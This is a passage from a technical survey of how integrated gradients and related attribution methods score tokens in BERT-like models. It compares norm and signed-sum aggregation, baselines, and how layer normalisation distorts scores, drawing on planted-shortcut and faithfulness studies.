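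The rotation changes the L2 norms from 1.41 and 1.41 to 2 and 0, but the signed sums stay at 2 and 0. A classifier that stored its embeddings in rotated form and undid the rotation before using them would make the same predictions as the original, but its norms would rank the tokens differently. The norm therefore depends partly on how the model stores a word, although the axes of a real transformer are not entirely arbitrary, because layer normalisation applies a separate learned scale to each dimension.

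The signed sum is better justified in theory for integrated gradients, but two experiments with BERT strongly favoured norms.

### Five properties on three tasks

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, noticed that earlier studies combined dimension scores in different ways, and they tried the two most common, the mean and the L2 norm. They used three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are a set of film reviews and a set of tweets, both labelled by sentiment. For each dataset they trained BERT and two older networks, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time.

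They measured five properties of the explanations. One was agreement with the words that people had marked. Another was faithfulness, which they tested by masking the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens, then 20 per cent and so on, and recording how quickly the model's performance fell. They also checked whether the scores could predict the model's confidence, whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations, and whether this holds for similar texts within one model. They then rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five. The results for BERT were:

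| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

For gradient times input, switching from the mean to the L2 norm more than doubled the average on e-SNLI and on tweets. On film reviews, the mean did worse than random scores. The switch also helped with the older networks, though the gain was small for the convolutional network on tweets (0.613 to 0.636).

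Atanasova and colleagues conjecture that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between them, while the L2 norm amplifies them. The number of values cannot be the whole explanation, because plain gradients have just as many and their mean did almost as well as their norm. Cancellation between positive and negative values would explain why the mean did worse than the norm for gradient times input. It would also explain why plain gradients showed almost no gap if their absolute values were averaged, since the "mean" would then be an L1 norm divided by 768. Captum, a widely used attribution library, returns absolute values for plain gradients by default.

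Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, distinguish signed importance measures from absolute ones. They complain that papers often omit which kind was used, so readers can find out only from the code.

An average over five properties can also hide differences between them. In at least one case, the mean did better than the norm: with gradient times input on the convolutional network, it better predicted the model's confidence. This makes sense because a signed score preserves information about how far the output moved. But on agreement with human annotators, the averaged scores were close to those from untrained networks, or worse.

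Atanasova and colleagues did not test integrated gradients. The closest method they tested is gradient times input, which is the one-step version of integrated gradients with a zero baseline. That baseline works poorly with BERT's layer normalisation.

### Planted shortcuts

Agreement with human annotators is a doubtful standard for faithfulness, because a model may classify a text correctly for reasons no person would give. Bastings and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance what the model would rely on. They inserted artificial words that revealed the label into the training data, checked that the model had learned to use them, and counted how often each attribution method ranked those words at the top.

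They used three types of shortcut, all built from new tokens, such as #0 and #1, that did not occur in the original texts:

- With a single-token shortcut, #0 means that the label is 0 and #1 means that it is 1.
- With a token-in-context shortcut, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- With an ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens appear and the label depends on which comes first.

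The two-token shortcuts imitate patterns that classifiers learn from real data. For instance, BERT models trained on film reviews can learn to rely on a phrase like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, although "3" alone doesn't indicate whether the review is positive or negative.

To create each example, they took a random text, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut alone. These examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

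They did this for SST-2, for the much longer film reviews in the IMDB dataset, and for Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. With three types of shortcut for each dataset, there were nine tasks, and they trained a BERT model and an LSTM for each task.

Two checks confirmed that the planted tokens were the most important. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the BERT models classified at least 99.7 per cent of texts correctly. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, which is chance level, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the BERT models had also learned the real task.

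The main measure was precision, the share of shortcut tokens among the one or two highest-ranked tokens, depending on how many tokens the shortcut had. The table gives BERT's precision for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order. "Logit" and "probability" refer to the output that the method explained.

| Method and rule | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
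| Plain gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Plain gradient of the logit, mean | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, signed sum | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, signed sum: zero baseline | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| [MASK] baseline, logit | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
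| [MASK] baseline, probability (1,000 steps) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.29 |
| [PAD] baseline, logit | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| [PAD] baseline, probability | 0.81, 0.18, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.31, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.37, 0.12 |

Plain gradients found the shortcut almost every time with a norm, with no difference between L1 and L2, but precision fell to about 0.4 with the mean. On the toxicity data, the norm ranked all the shortcut tokens within the first one or two places, while finding them all with the mean of the logit's gradient meant going through an average of 48 to 72 places.

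Bastings and colleagues believe the same mistake spoiled an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which used means for both plain and integrated gradients. That study found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

The best version of integrated gradients, with a [MASK] baseline and the logit as output, averaged 0.65 over the nine tasks, against 0.98 for the gradient norm. The [PAD] baseline, which Wu and colleagues also use, did well only on the simplest shortcut in SST-2. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 improved results only a little.

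### How far the results reach

Bastings and colleagues computed every integrated-gradients score as a signed sum and never tried integrated gradients with a norm. Their best and worst methods also differ in other ways, since the gradient norm involves no baseline, displacement or integration. Their BERT results therefore cannot separate the effect of choosing a signed sum or a norm from the effects of these other choices.

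The poor results for the mean of plain gradients do not carry over to signed sums of integrated gradients either. The sum of a token's gradients is the rate at which the output changes when all 768 numbers rise by the same amount, and no change of wording corresponds to that. Layer normalisation cancels a uniform rise because it subtracts the mean, so gradients computed before the first layer normalisation add up to zero for every token, apart from rounding errors. A signed sum of integrated gradients instead follows the displacement from the baseline to the actual word, which is a meaningful direction.

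The LSTM results show that signed sums can work. Gradient times input with a signed sum found the single-token shortcut every time on all three datasets, while the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored only 0.37 on single tokens in the toxicity data and about 0.5 on most of the two-token tasks. Neither rule was better for both networks. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

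The test measures whether a method finds influential tokens, regardless of whether it gets their direction right. On BERT, this may explain some of the signed sum's misses on the two-token shortcuts, where a token could plausibly lower the output on its own. But it doesn't explain the precision of 0.29 on single tokens in SST-2, because a token that determines the label should receive a large positive score, and a faithful signed method would rank it at the top.

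Together, the two studies suggest that the rule matters a good deal for BERT. Atanasova and colleagues raise the score of gradient times input on e-SNLI from 0.364 to 0.796 by changing only the rule. When they keep the L2 norm and switch from plain gradient to gradient times input, the score barely changes (0.781 to 0.796).

*Jacobian Scopes* makes a similar comparison on newer models, using the L2 norm throughout. It tests six language models with one to four billion parameters on two tasks, erasing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct word falls. In all twelve combinations of model and task, the falls for plain gradients and gradient times input differ by at most 0.11, while most of the falls are between 1 and 1.8. Multiplying by the input seems to do little harm as long as the token score is then computed with a norm.

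Even with a norm, integrated gradients does not always perform well. In the same tests, integrated gradients with the L2 norm scored only 0.69 for the three-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one task, while gradient times input with the same norm scored 1.12. For the largest Gemma model on the translation task, integrated gradients was the best method.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what planted shortcuts can prove. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes them as useful because they provide a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human annotations cannot provide. Madsen and colleagues accept the results for the models with planted shortcuts but object that they do not transfer to other models, because Bastings and colleagues found that performance depends on the model and the task. The results also come from a single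 training run for each model. They are good evidence that a badly chosen rule can hide an obvious cue, but weaker evidence about which rule suits an ordinary SST-2 classifier.

### Current practice

Researchers still use both rules, usually without testing one against the other. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses the L1 norm for plain gradients and a signed sum for gradient times input. This division makes sense because the size of a gradient is meaningful by itself, whereas products of displacement and gradient are shares of a total. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, also uses the signed sum for gradient times input.

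Recent work that relies on completeness sums the dimension scores with their signs. *LIG* sums over dimensions and rescales so that the contributions of all tokens to a part of the network total 1. Aswal and Hudelot (2026) do the same in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, for models that write a text by filling in masked positions over many steps. They interpret a positive token score as support for the model's answer and a negative one as opposition.

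One of the paper's examples asks whether "channel" has the same meaning in two sentences, one of which mentions the English Channel. The model correctly answers yes. In the earliest layers "France" has a negative score, so it counts against that answer, but by the middle layers its score is positive. A norm is never negative, so using one as the token score would have hidden this change.

Signed token scores are awkward for measuring how much attribution a group of tokens receives, because positive and negative tokens also cancel. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared a model's reliance on text with its reliance on an image. They summed each token's signed dimension scores, took the absolute value of each sum, and added these values within each group. Aswal and Hudelot use the same procedure to measure how deep in the network the attribution lies. It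 prevents cancellation between tokens but not between dimensions within a token, so the scores (1, −1) still give |1 − 1| = 0.

Norms are common when the aim is to find influential tokens. *DBR* (2025) takes the L2 norm of each token's integrated-gradients scores and treats the highest-ranked tokens as probable shortcuts, to make the model less dependent on them. The experiment by Bastings and colleagues did not include this combination of integrated gradients and the L2 norm. Wu and colleagues also use the L2 norm, after applying their top-K filter.

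Papers that use the same software can still combine dimension scores differently. Jiang and colleagues and Achara and colleagues both computed their attributions with Captum. Jiang and colleagues added the dimension scores, while Achara and colleagues ranked tokens by the L2 norm and used the signed sum for the completeness check.

They then tested the ranking on 100 medical questions for each of two language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the top-ranked token's embedding with zeros changed the model's uncertainty by 0.038 more than replacing a random token's embedding in one model, and by 0.045 more in the other. They measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, which a ranking by norm cannot predict.

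## How the baseline and layer normalisation shape the scores

Two correct applications of integrated gradients to the same classifier and review can give different dimension scores if they use different baselines. Suppose one dimension of the embedding of "weird" has the value 0.30 and an average gradient of 0.5. Its score is 0.15 with a baseline value of 0, 0.025 with a baseline value of 0.25, and 0 with a baseline value of 0.30. In practice, the average gradient also changes, because a different baseline gives a different path.

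A dimension scores zero when the token and the baseline have the same value there, however much the classifier relies on it. In its analysis of attention, *LIG* uses one baseline that sets every token's vector equal to that of the token under study. That token then matches the baseline on every dimension, so its contribution to itself is always zero. *LIG* instead takes this contribution from a zero baseline and rescales it to match the other tokens. For example, suppose the zero baseline gives 0.2 for the token itself and 0.8 for the others. If the special baseline gives 0.4 for the others, which is half as much, the token's own contribution is also halved, to 0.1.

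The same rule affects the score of BERT's classification token. Seldon's example keeps the token in the baseline, so its score is always zero. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, used a zero baseline with BERT and found that integrated gradients overemphasised the token in a film review. Neither result shows how much the classifier uses the token.

### Four ways to represent a missing word

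Most work on text uses one of four baselines, and each is open to an objection.

| Baseline | What fills each position | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | No token has this embedding |
| [PAD] | The padding token | The model normally disregards padding |
| [MASK] | The token that hides words in BERT's pretraining | Fine-tuning usually hides no words |
| Mean | The average of all vocabulary embeddings | No token has this embedding |

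*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defends the use of padding, arguing that the model learns to treat it as uninformative because it appears in training texts regardless of their content or label. However, BERT normally runs with an attention mask that stops other tokens from attending to padding. A [PAD] baseline replaces words with padding in positions that the mask leaves open, where the model has had little chance to learn what padding means.

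The choice between a baseline of real tokens and a baseline of zeros also determines whether a word's position contributes to the displacement. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each vocabulary vector. Suppose that the value 0.30 for "weird" is the sum of 0.10 from the vocabulary, 0.15 from the position and 0.05 from the segment. If [PAD], with a vocabulary value of 0.08, replaces "weird", the baseline value is 0.28. The position and segment values cancel, so the displacement is only 0.02. If the baseline is zero for the whole sum, the displacement is 0.30, and half of it comes from the word's position.

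A similar choice of baseline arises outside language in *Beyond Attention* (2026), which explains a transformer that reads the abundance of microbes in a sample. Each token is the sum of a fixed vector for the species and a vector for its abundance. One baseline kept the species vector and replaced only the abundance vector, while the other set both to zero. In preliminary runs with the same integration settings, the scores added up to much closer to the correct total with the first baseline. The paper leaves a systematic comparison to later work.

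### A comparison on RoBERTa

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared all four baselines on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They kept the special tokens in every baseline and computed attributions with 300 steps for 4,735 tweets and sentences. They then removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the rating changed. In a second test, they kept only those words.

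The choice of baseline made little difference. Zero, [PAD] and mean embeddings did about equally well in both tests. [MASK] did slightly but consistently worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Raising the step count from 50 to 1,000 hardly changed the results.

The completeness check put the baselines in a different order. The scores came closest to the correct total with [MASK], zero was a little behind, and [PAD] and mean embeddings were furthest off. However, [MASK] produced the worst ranking of words on this model. A small error in the total is evidence that the program has integrated accurately along its path, but the path may still start from a poor baseline.

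Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero embeddings as the baseline, partly because they wanted the model's rating of the baseline to be close to 0, so that the word scores would add up to the rating of the text itself. Zero embeddings came closest for most text lengths. This criterion makes the scores easier to read on a scale where 0 means no agency, but it has little to do with faithfulness.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found instead that [MASK] was the best baseline for integrated gradients in its planted-shortcut experiment with BERT. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither ranking of baselines is likely to hold in general. Layer normalisation is also a more specific reason to expect problems with the zero baseline in BERT.

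### What layer normalisation does to the sum of the scores

Layer normalisation cancels a uniform rise in a token's numbers. Because it divides by the standard deviation, it also cancels the effect of multiplying them all by the same positive factor. The vectors (1, 1, 5, 5) and (2, 2, 10, 10) both become (−1, −1, 1, 1). *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) counts these as two directions per token in which a small change doesn't affect the output. The seven tokens of "seem weird and distanced" therefore have 14 such directions in each normalisation.

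The cancellation is slightly imperfect because programs add a tiny constant ε to the variance before taking its square root, which avoids dividing by zero when all the numbers are equal. In Hugging Face's BERT, ε is 10⁻¹².

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the consequences for gradient times input, the one-step version of integrated gradients. Let xᵢ be the numbers that enter a layer normalisation and yᵢ the numbers that leave it, before the learned scale and shift. The score of xᵢ is R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the model's output, and R(yᵢ) has the same form. Then

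Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) × Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

The vector (1, 1, 5, 5) has a variance of 4. With BERT's ε, the factor in brackets is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, so the scores that enter the normalisation add up to almost zero, regardless of the total of the scores that leave it. Ali and colleagues call this a "relevance collapse".

The sum of xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes as the whole vector x is scaled up. This scaling has almost no effect after layer normalisation, so the sum is almost zero.

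The individual scores can still be large. Suppose f is the fourth normalised number, which is 1 for the vector (1, 1, 5, 5). A small increase in the fourth input raises f by 0.25 times that increase, and a small increase in the third lowers f by the same amount. The first two have no effect. The four scores are 0, 0, −1.25 and 1.25. They add up to 0, although f is 1, and two of them are larger in size than f.

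The signed sum of these scores is 0, while their L2 norm is 1.77. This may partly explain why norms did so much better than means for gradient times input in Atanasova and colleagues' tests of BERT. If the scores belong to vectors that go straight into a layer normalisation, their signed sum is close to zero for both important and unimportant tokens.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. In the example, this means dividing by a fixed 2, even though the divisor depends on the inputs. The scores become −0.125, −0.125, −0.625 and 1.875, which add up to 1. They found a similar but milder problem in attention and solved it in the same way, by holding the attention weights constant. With both changes, their method did better than the existing ones on most of the tasks they tried, including sentiment classification on SST-2. However, it breaks implementation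 invariance, because two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores.

### Why a path from zero goes wrong

Integrated gradients should in principle avoid the collapse, because completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the correct total. But with a zero baseline, the program may not sample any points on the part of the path where the output changes.

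Suppose that every token's vector goes straight into a layer normalisation. On the line from zero, the embeddings at position α are αE. Multiplying by α makes no difference after normalisation unless α is extremely small, so

F(αE) = F(E)

along nearly the entire line. All the change from F(0) to F(E) takes place close to zero, where the variance of the shrunken vector is comparable to ε. For the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) and BERT's ε, the normalised vector reaches 99 per cent of its final size at α = 0.0000035. For a vector with a standard deviation of 0.05, it does so at α = 0.00014. If a program uses 1,000 evenly spaced steps, the first one lies at α = 0.001, by which point the change is over.

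The gradients that the program does collect follow a simple rule. Differentiating both sides of F(αE) = F(E) with respect to E gives α × ∇F(αE) = ∇F(E), where ∇F stands for all the gradients together. The gradient at position α is therefore the gradient at the input divided by α. At the k-th of m steps, α is k/m, so the average over all the steps is

∇F(E) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The sum in brackets is 1 for one step, 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000 steps. Each extra step multiplies every dimension score of every token by the same number, so the ranking of the scores and the ranking of the tokens by L2 norm are the same as with a single step.

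The table shows this for the example where f is the fourth normalised number. The correct total is 1 because f is 0 at the zero baseline and 1 at the input.

| Calculation | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 0 | −6.48 | 6.48 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps | 0 | 0 | −9.36 | 9.36 | 0 |
| Exact integral, ε = 10⁻¹² | −0.125 | −0.125 | −18.38 | 19.63 | 1 |
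| Exact integral, ε = 10⁻⁵ | −0.125 | −0.125 | −8.30 | 9.55 | 1 |

The exact scores are hardly more reliable than the approximate ones. Changing ε from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ halves the fourth dimension's score but barely changes the output. Engineers add ε only to prevent division by zero, so a score that depends on it this strongly cannot measure what the classifier has learned about the word.

*LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on image transformers, proves the general result that, for any fixed number of steps, integrated gradients through a layer normalisation with a zero baseline approaches zero as ε shrinks. The proof concerns the total over the dimensions, and this total also vanishes in the table.

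This derivation may explain a result with planted shortcuts. On all nine BERT tasks, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input, despite its extra steps. The derivation predicts the same ranking for both. It would also help to explain why the precision was low, because the signed sum of every token is almost zero and the ranking then depends on the remainder left by ε and rounding errors. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* warns that integrated gradients "may give very poor results for NLP models", but does not trace the problem to this cause.

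Checking whether the scores stay stable as the step count rises would not reveal the fault. Mersha and Kalita found stable attributions at 25, 50 and 100 steps with a zero baseline, but in the situation described here, the ranking would be perfectly stable at all three step counts and the total would still be wrong. Their scores are not necessarily affected, because their method also computes scores at every layer of the network, where the derivation may not apply. Comparing the total with F(E) − F(0) would show whether they are.

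### When the result applies

BERT's input passes through several stages before the first attention layer, and a program can compute attributions at any of them. The collapse depends on which stage's vector the program uses.

| Attributed vector | What a zero baseline removes | Does the total collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of vocabulary, position and segment vectors | All three | Yes |
| Vocabulary vector alone | Only the word | Not in general |
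| Vector after the first layer normalisation | The whole normalised vector | Not in general |

Ali and colleagues attribute the output to embeddings that already include position, so their scores can collapse at the first normalisation of a model like BERT. If the baseline zeroes only the vocabulary vector, the position and segment vectors stay at full size. The normalised vector then encodes only position and segment at the start of the path and gradually gains information about the word, so evenly spaced steps can capture the change.

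After the first normalisation, the path from zero leads into the attention layer, and the next normalisation acts on a sum of several parts. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that a small model made only of layer normalisation and attention easily learned to give the same answer at every scale, apart from a small error due to a bias, a constant that the model adds to its input. In a full transformer, the residual connections also make the output depend on scale. The trained model offset much of this dependence by producing attention outputs that were longer than the vectors they were added to. Scaling may therefore have a weaker effect than one would expect even here, but the effect no longer cancels exactly.

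The size of ε also matters. It is 10⁻⁵ in the Hugging Face version of RoBERTa, ten million times its value in BERT. With this larger ε, if a vector has a standard deviation of 0.05, its normalised version reaches 99 per cent of its final size at about α = 0.4, and 300 steps would sample the change well. This could be one reason why the zero baseline worked well for Aghababaei and colleagues. They may also have computed attributions for a vector that the problem does not affect.

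With a [PAD] or [MASK] baseline, the path connects two vectors of ordinary size, and the total score does not shrink to almost zero. Part of the problem remains with a single step, which Wu and colleagues use for their main results. The displacement is the token's vector minus the padding vector. If these vectors go straight into a layer normalisation, the products of the gradient and the token's own vector sum to almost zero, so a signed sum of the scores would come almost entirely from the subtracted padding vector. The L2 norm that Wu and colleagues use avoids this, but the individual scores still depend on the model's padding vector.

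### Paths that stay close to real words

Even with a better baseline, integrated gradients is open to the objection that the points on the straight line between the baseline and the input embedding match no real word. Layer normalisation corrects the scale of an interpolated vector but not its direction, so the later layers still receive vectors unlike those that real words produce.

The discretized paths of Sanyal and Ren start at the word and move towards the baseline. At each step, the program searches the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and picks one as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that every dimension lies between its value in the word and its value in the baseline. Suppose the word is (4, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the anchor is (3, 2). The 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 2 does not lie between 0 and 1, so the program replaces it with a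 value one step away from the word, which is 0.9 if there are ten steps. The path passes through (3, 0.9), and the next search begins from the anchor.

One version of the method picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range. If the word and the baseline have the same value on a dimension, that value cannot change in either version, so the dimension still scores zero.

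To check that the points had moved closer to the vocabulary, Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from each point to the nearest real word. For BERT on SST-2, it fell from 0.302 on the straight line to 0.249 with the smallest-adjustment version and 0.173 with the other. The smallest-adjustment version explained the model better despite its longer distance, which suggests that unfamiliar points are not the whole problem. Removing the top-scoring words lowered the predicted probability by 0.292 with that version and by 0.272 with the other, and the smallest-adjustment version also produced the larger drop on the two other sentiment datasets.

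For RoBERTa, the gains mostly disappeared. On SST-2, the straight line gave a drop of 0.222 and the better discretized path gave 0.227. On the IMDB reviews, the straight line did better, with 0.226 against 0.198. Aghababaei and colleagues left discretized paths out of their comparison for this reason and because searching for neighbouring words takes a lot of computation. Such paths are also limited because the words at the same step need not make sense together, even if every point lies near some word.

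### Where the path fails in large language models

*Jacobian Scopes* examines the gradients at separate points on the path and locates the problem near the baseline. In its example, the language model LLaMA-3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal", and the gradient at the input highlights the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients with a zero baseline instead attributes most of the prediction to the first few tokens.

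At α = 0.01, where the input is almost all zeros, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of what they are. The gradients at this α were also large, so they dominated the average. Halfway along the path, the highest values often belonged to words such as "and".

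Normalisation probably contributes to the large gradients. LLaMA uses a variant that divides by the size of the vector without subtracting the mean, and gradients through it also grow as 1/α near zero. The rest of the derivation does not apply to LLaMA, because it normalises only a copy of each vector and passes the original on to later layers.

The paper concludes that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs", which is stronger than its benchmark supports. The method performed about as well as gradient times input for the Qwen models, and some of the differences for other models depended on whether the top-ranked tokens were replaced with zeros, as in the main test, or with padding, as in a second run. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word, where a larger fall is better.

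| Model and task | Erased with | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters, last word of a passage | Zeros | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| | Padding | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, 4 billion, translation | Zeros | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| | Padding | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA, 3 billion, last word of a passage | Zeros | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| | Padding | 0.77 | 1.32 |

For Gemma, integrated gradients performed much worse in one comparison and better in another, but both differences disappeared when padding replaced zeros. For LLaMA, integrated gradients still performed much worse. Choosing what to use in place of missing information is therefore as much a problem for the test as for the method.

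### Baselines that a model has learned

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a baseline is meaningful only if the model learned during training to treat it as missing information. Their model, Steerling-8B, writes text by filling in masked positions. It was trained on texts with anything from a few to nearly all of their tokens masked, so [MASK] came to mean "no information at this position". They therefore use [MASK] as the baseline for integrated gradients. They argue that most language models, which learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, have no comparable baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

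BERT falls somewhere between the two. Its pretraining replaced about 12 per cent of tokens with [MASK], so the token is a normal input, but a text made up entirely of [MASK] is not. Fine-tuning on SST-2 normally involves no masks, so the classifier may handle them worse afterwards. This fits the mixed results of [MASK] with BERT and BERTAgent. A developer could mask some words during fine-tuning, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did in their earlier work on faithfulness.

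Steerling-8B was trained with either [MASK] or a real token in each position, never a vector 30 per cent of the way from one to the other. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the integration path as consisting of states that the model was trained on, but this is true only of its two ends. They define a token's contribution as the change in the output when [MASK] replaces the token. Measuring that change directly takes one extra run of the model per token and requires no intermediate vectors.

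## Why many dimensions score low, and what "noise" can mean

Even with a well-chosen baseline, most of a token's 768 dimension scores are likely to be small. Wu and colleagues regard dimensions that score low across tokens as noise. A dimension that the classifier doesn't use gets a low score, but so do many dimensions that it uses.

### Causes of a low score

A dimension score is a displacement multiplied by an average gradient, so it is small whenever either factor is small. The table shows four made-up dimensions that all score 0.0005.

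| Cause | Displacement | Gradient along the line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small displacement | 0.001 | 0.5 throughout | 0.0005 |
| Small gradient | 0.5 | 0.001 throughout | 0.0005 |
| Gradient that changes sign | 0.5 | 0.4 in the first half, −0.398 in the second | 0.0005 |
| Credit spread over many dimensions | 0.05 | 0.01 throughout | 0.0005 |

A dimension with a small displacement, where the word and the baseline happen to have almost the same value, can score low even if the classifier is very sensitive to it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in images. With a black baseline, dark pixels get almost no attribution, and the heatmaps mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

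A low score caused by a small gradient is closest to what people usually mean by noise. The dimension's value for the word is far from its baseline, but the output hardly changes in response. But the gradient may be small only along the straight line from the baseline to the input, or only because other dimensions have already saturated the output.

When the gradient changes sign along the line, the dimension moves the output first one way and then the other. In the table, it raises the output by 0.1 over the first half of the line and lowers it by 0.0995 over the second half.

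The last dimension simply has a small share of a large total.

Small scores are unavoidable when the output is a probability, because a probability can change by at most 1. A sentence of 20 tokens has 15,360 dimension scores, so completeness limits their average to 1/15,360, or about 0.000065. For a text of 256 tokens, the limit is about 0.000005. Whether 0.0005 is a low score therefore depends on the length of the text and the other scores in it.

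The limit applies only to the average. Individual scores can be much larger if positive and negative ones offset each other. No such limit applies to logits, which can be any real number, or to one-step scores, which need not add up to the change in the output.

Multiplication also produces many small numbers by itself. If the displacements and average gradients of a token's dimensions followed two independent bell curves centred on zero, about 22 per cent of their products would lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 8 per cent of numbers drawn from a single bell curve. Real embeddings don't follow such neat distributions, but a plot of their scores could easily have a tall peak at zero even if the classifier used every dimension.

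### Four meanings of "noise"

"Noise" can refer to a score, a dimension, the classifier's behaviour or the calculation, and each meaning calls for a different check.

| Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A small score | Look at the score of one dimension of one token |
| A score that is small for every token | Compare the dimension's scores across many tokens and texts |
| A dimension the model does not use | Change the dimension and measure the output |
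| Error in the estimate | Recalculate the score with more steps |

Wu and colleagues start from dimensions whose scores are small for every token, a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce. In the bell-curve example, the probability that a dimension's score falls below a tenth of the standard deviation for all five word pieces of "seem weird and distanced" is 0.22⁵, or about 0.0005. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one of 768 dimensions to do so. If many do, there is probably a systematic reason.

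These dimensions may score low because the classifier ignores them, or because they have nearly the same value in every token and in the baseline, so their displacements are always small. A dimension of the second kind gives the classifier no information about the word, but the classifier may still depend on its value. For example, if the last number in the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) is 5 for every token and for the baseline, its score is always zero. Yet replacing it with 0 changes the other three numbers after layer normalisation from −1, −1 and 1 to −0.39, −0.39 and 1.69.

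Testing whether a model uses a dimension requires changing that dimension and measuring the effect. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) applies this kind of test to models that represent images and text in a shared space. Removing the directions it identifies as noise had no effect on image classification. Removing the same number of random directions usually lowered accuracy, although it slightly raised accuracy in one model, SigLIP2. The random removals serve as a control, since a model might tolerate the loss of any small set of directions. Each direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, so the result does not show which individual dimensions the models could do without.

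The second part of the sensitivity axiom means that a completely unused dimension scores exactly zero, and this holds for any number of steps. But in BERT, layer normalisation makes every number in a vector affect the others, so hardly any dimension is completely unused. The practical question is therefore whether a dimension's effect is negligible.

Estimation error can hide a large effect. In the saturation example, the exact score is 1, but a single step gives 0. Taking enough steps corrects this error, whereas an unused dimension scores zero with any number of steps. Wu and colleagues computed their example with one step, so it cannot show whether a low score comes from estimation error or an unused dimension.

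### A score of zero for a number that matters

*HCDIR* (2023), which presents a system to detect and tone down hateful comments, takes a score of zero to mean that removing the feature would probably make little difference. A counterexample is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues used it with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3).

Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores are exact and add up to the full change in the output.

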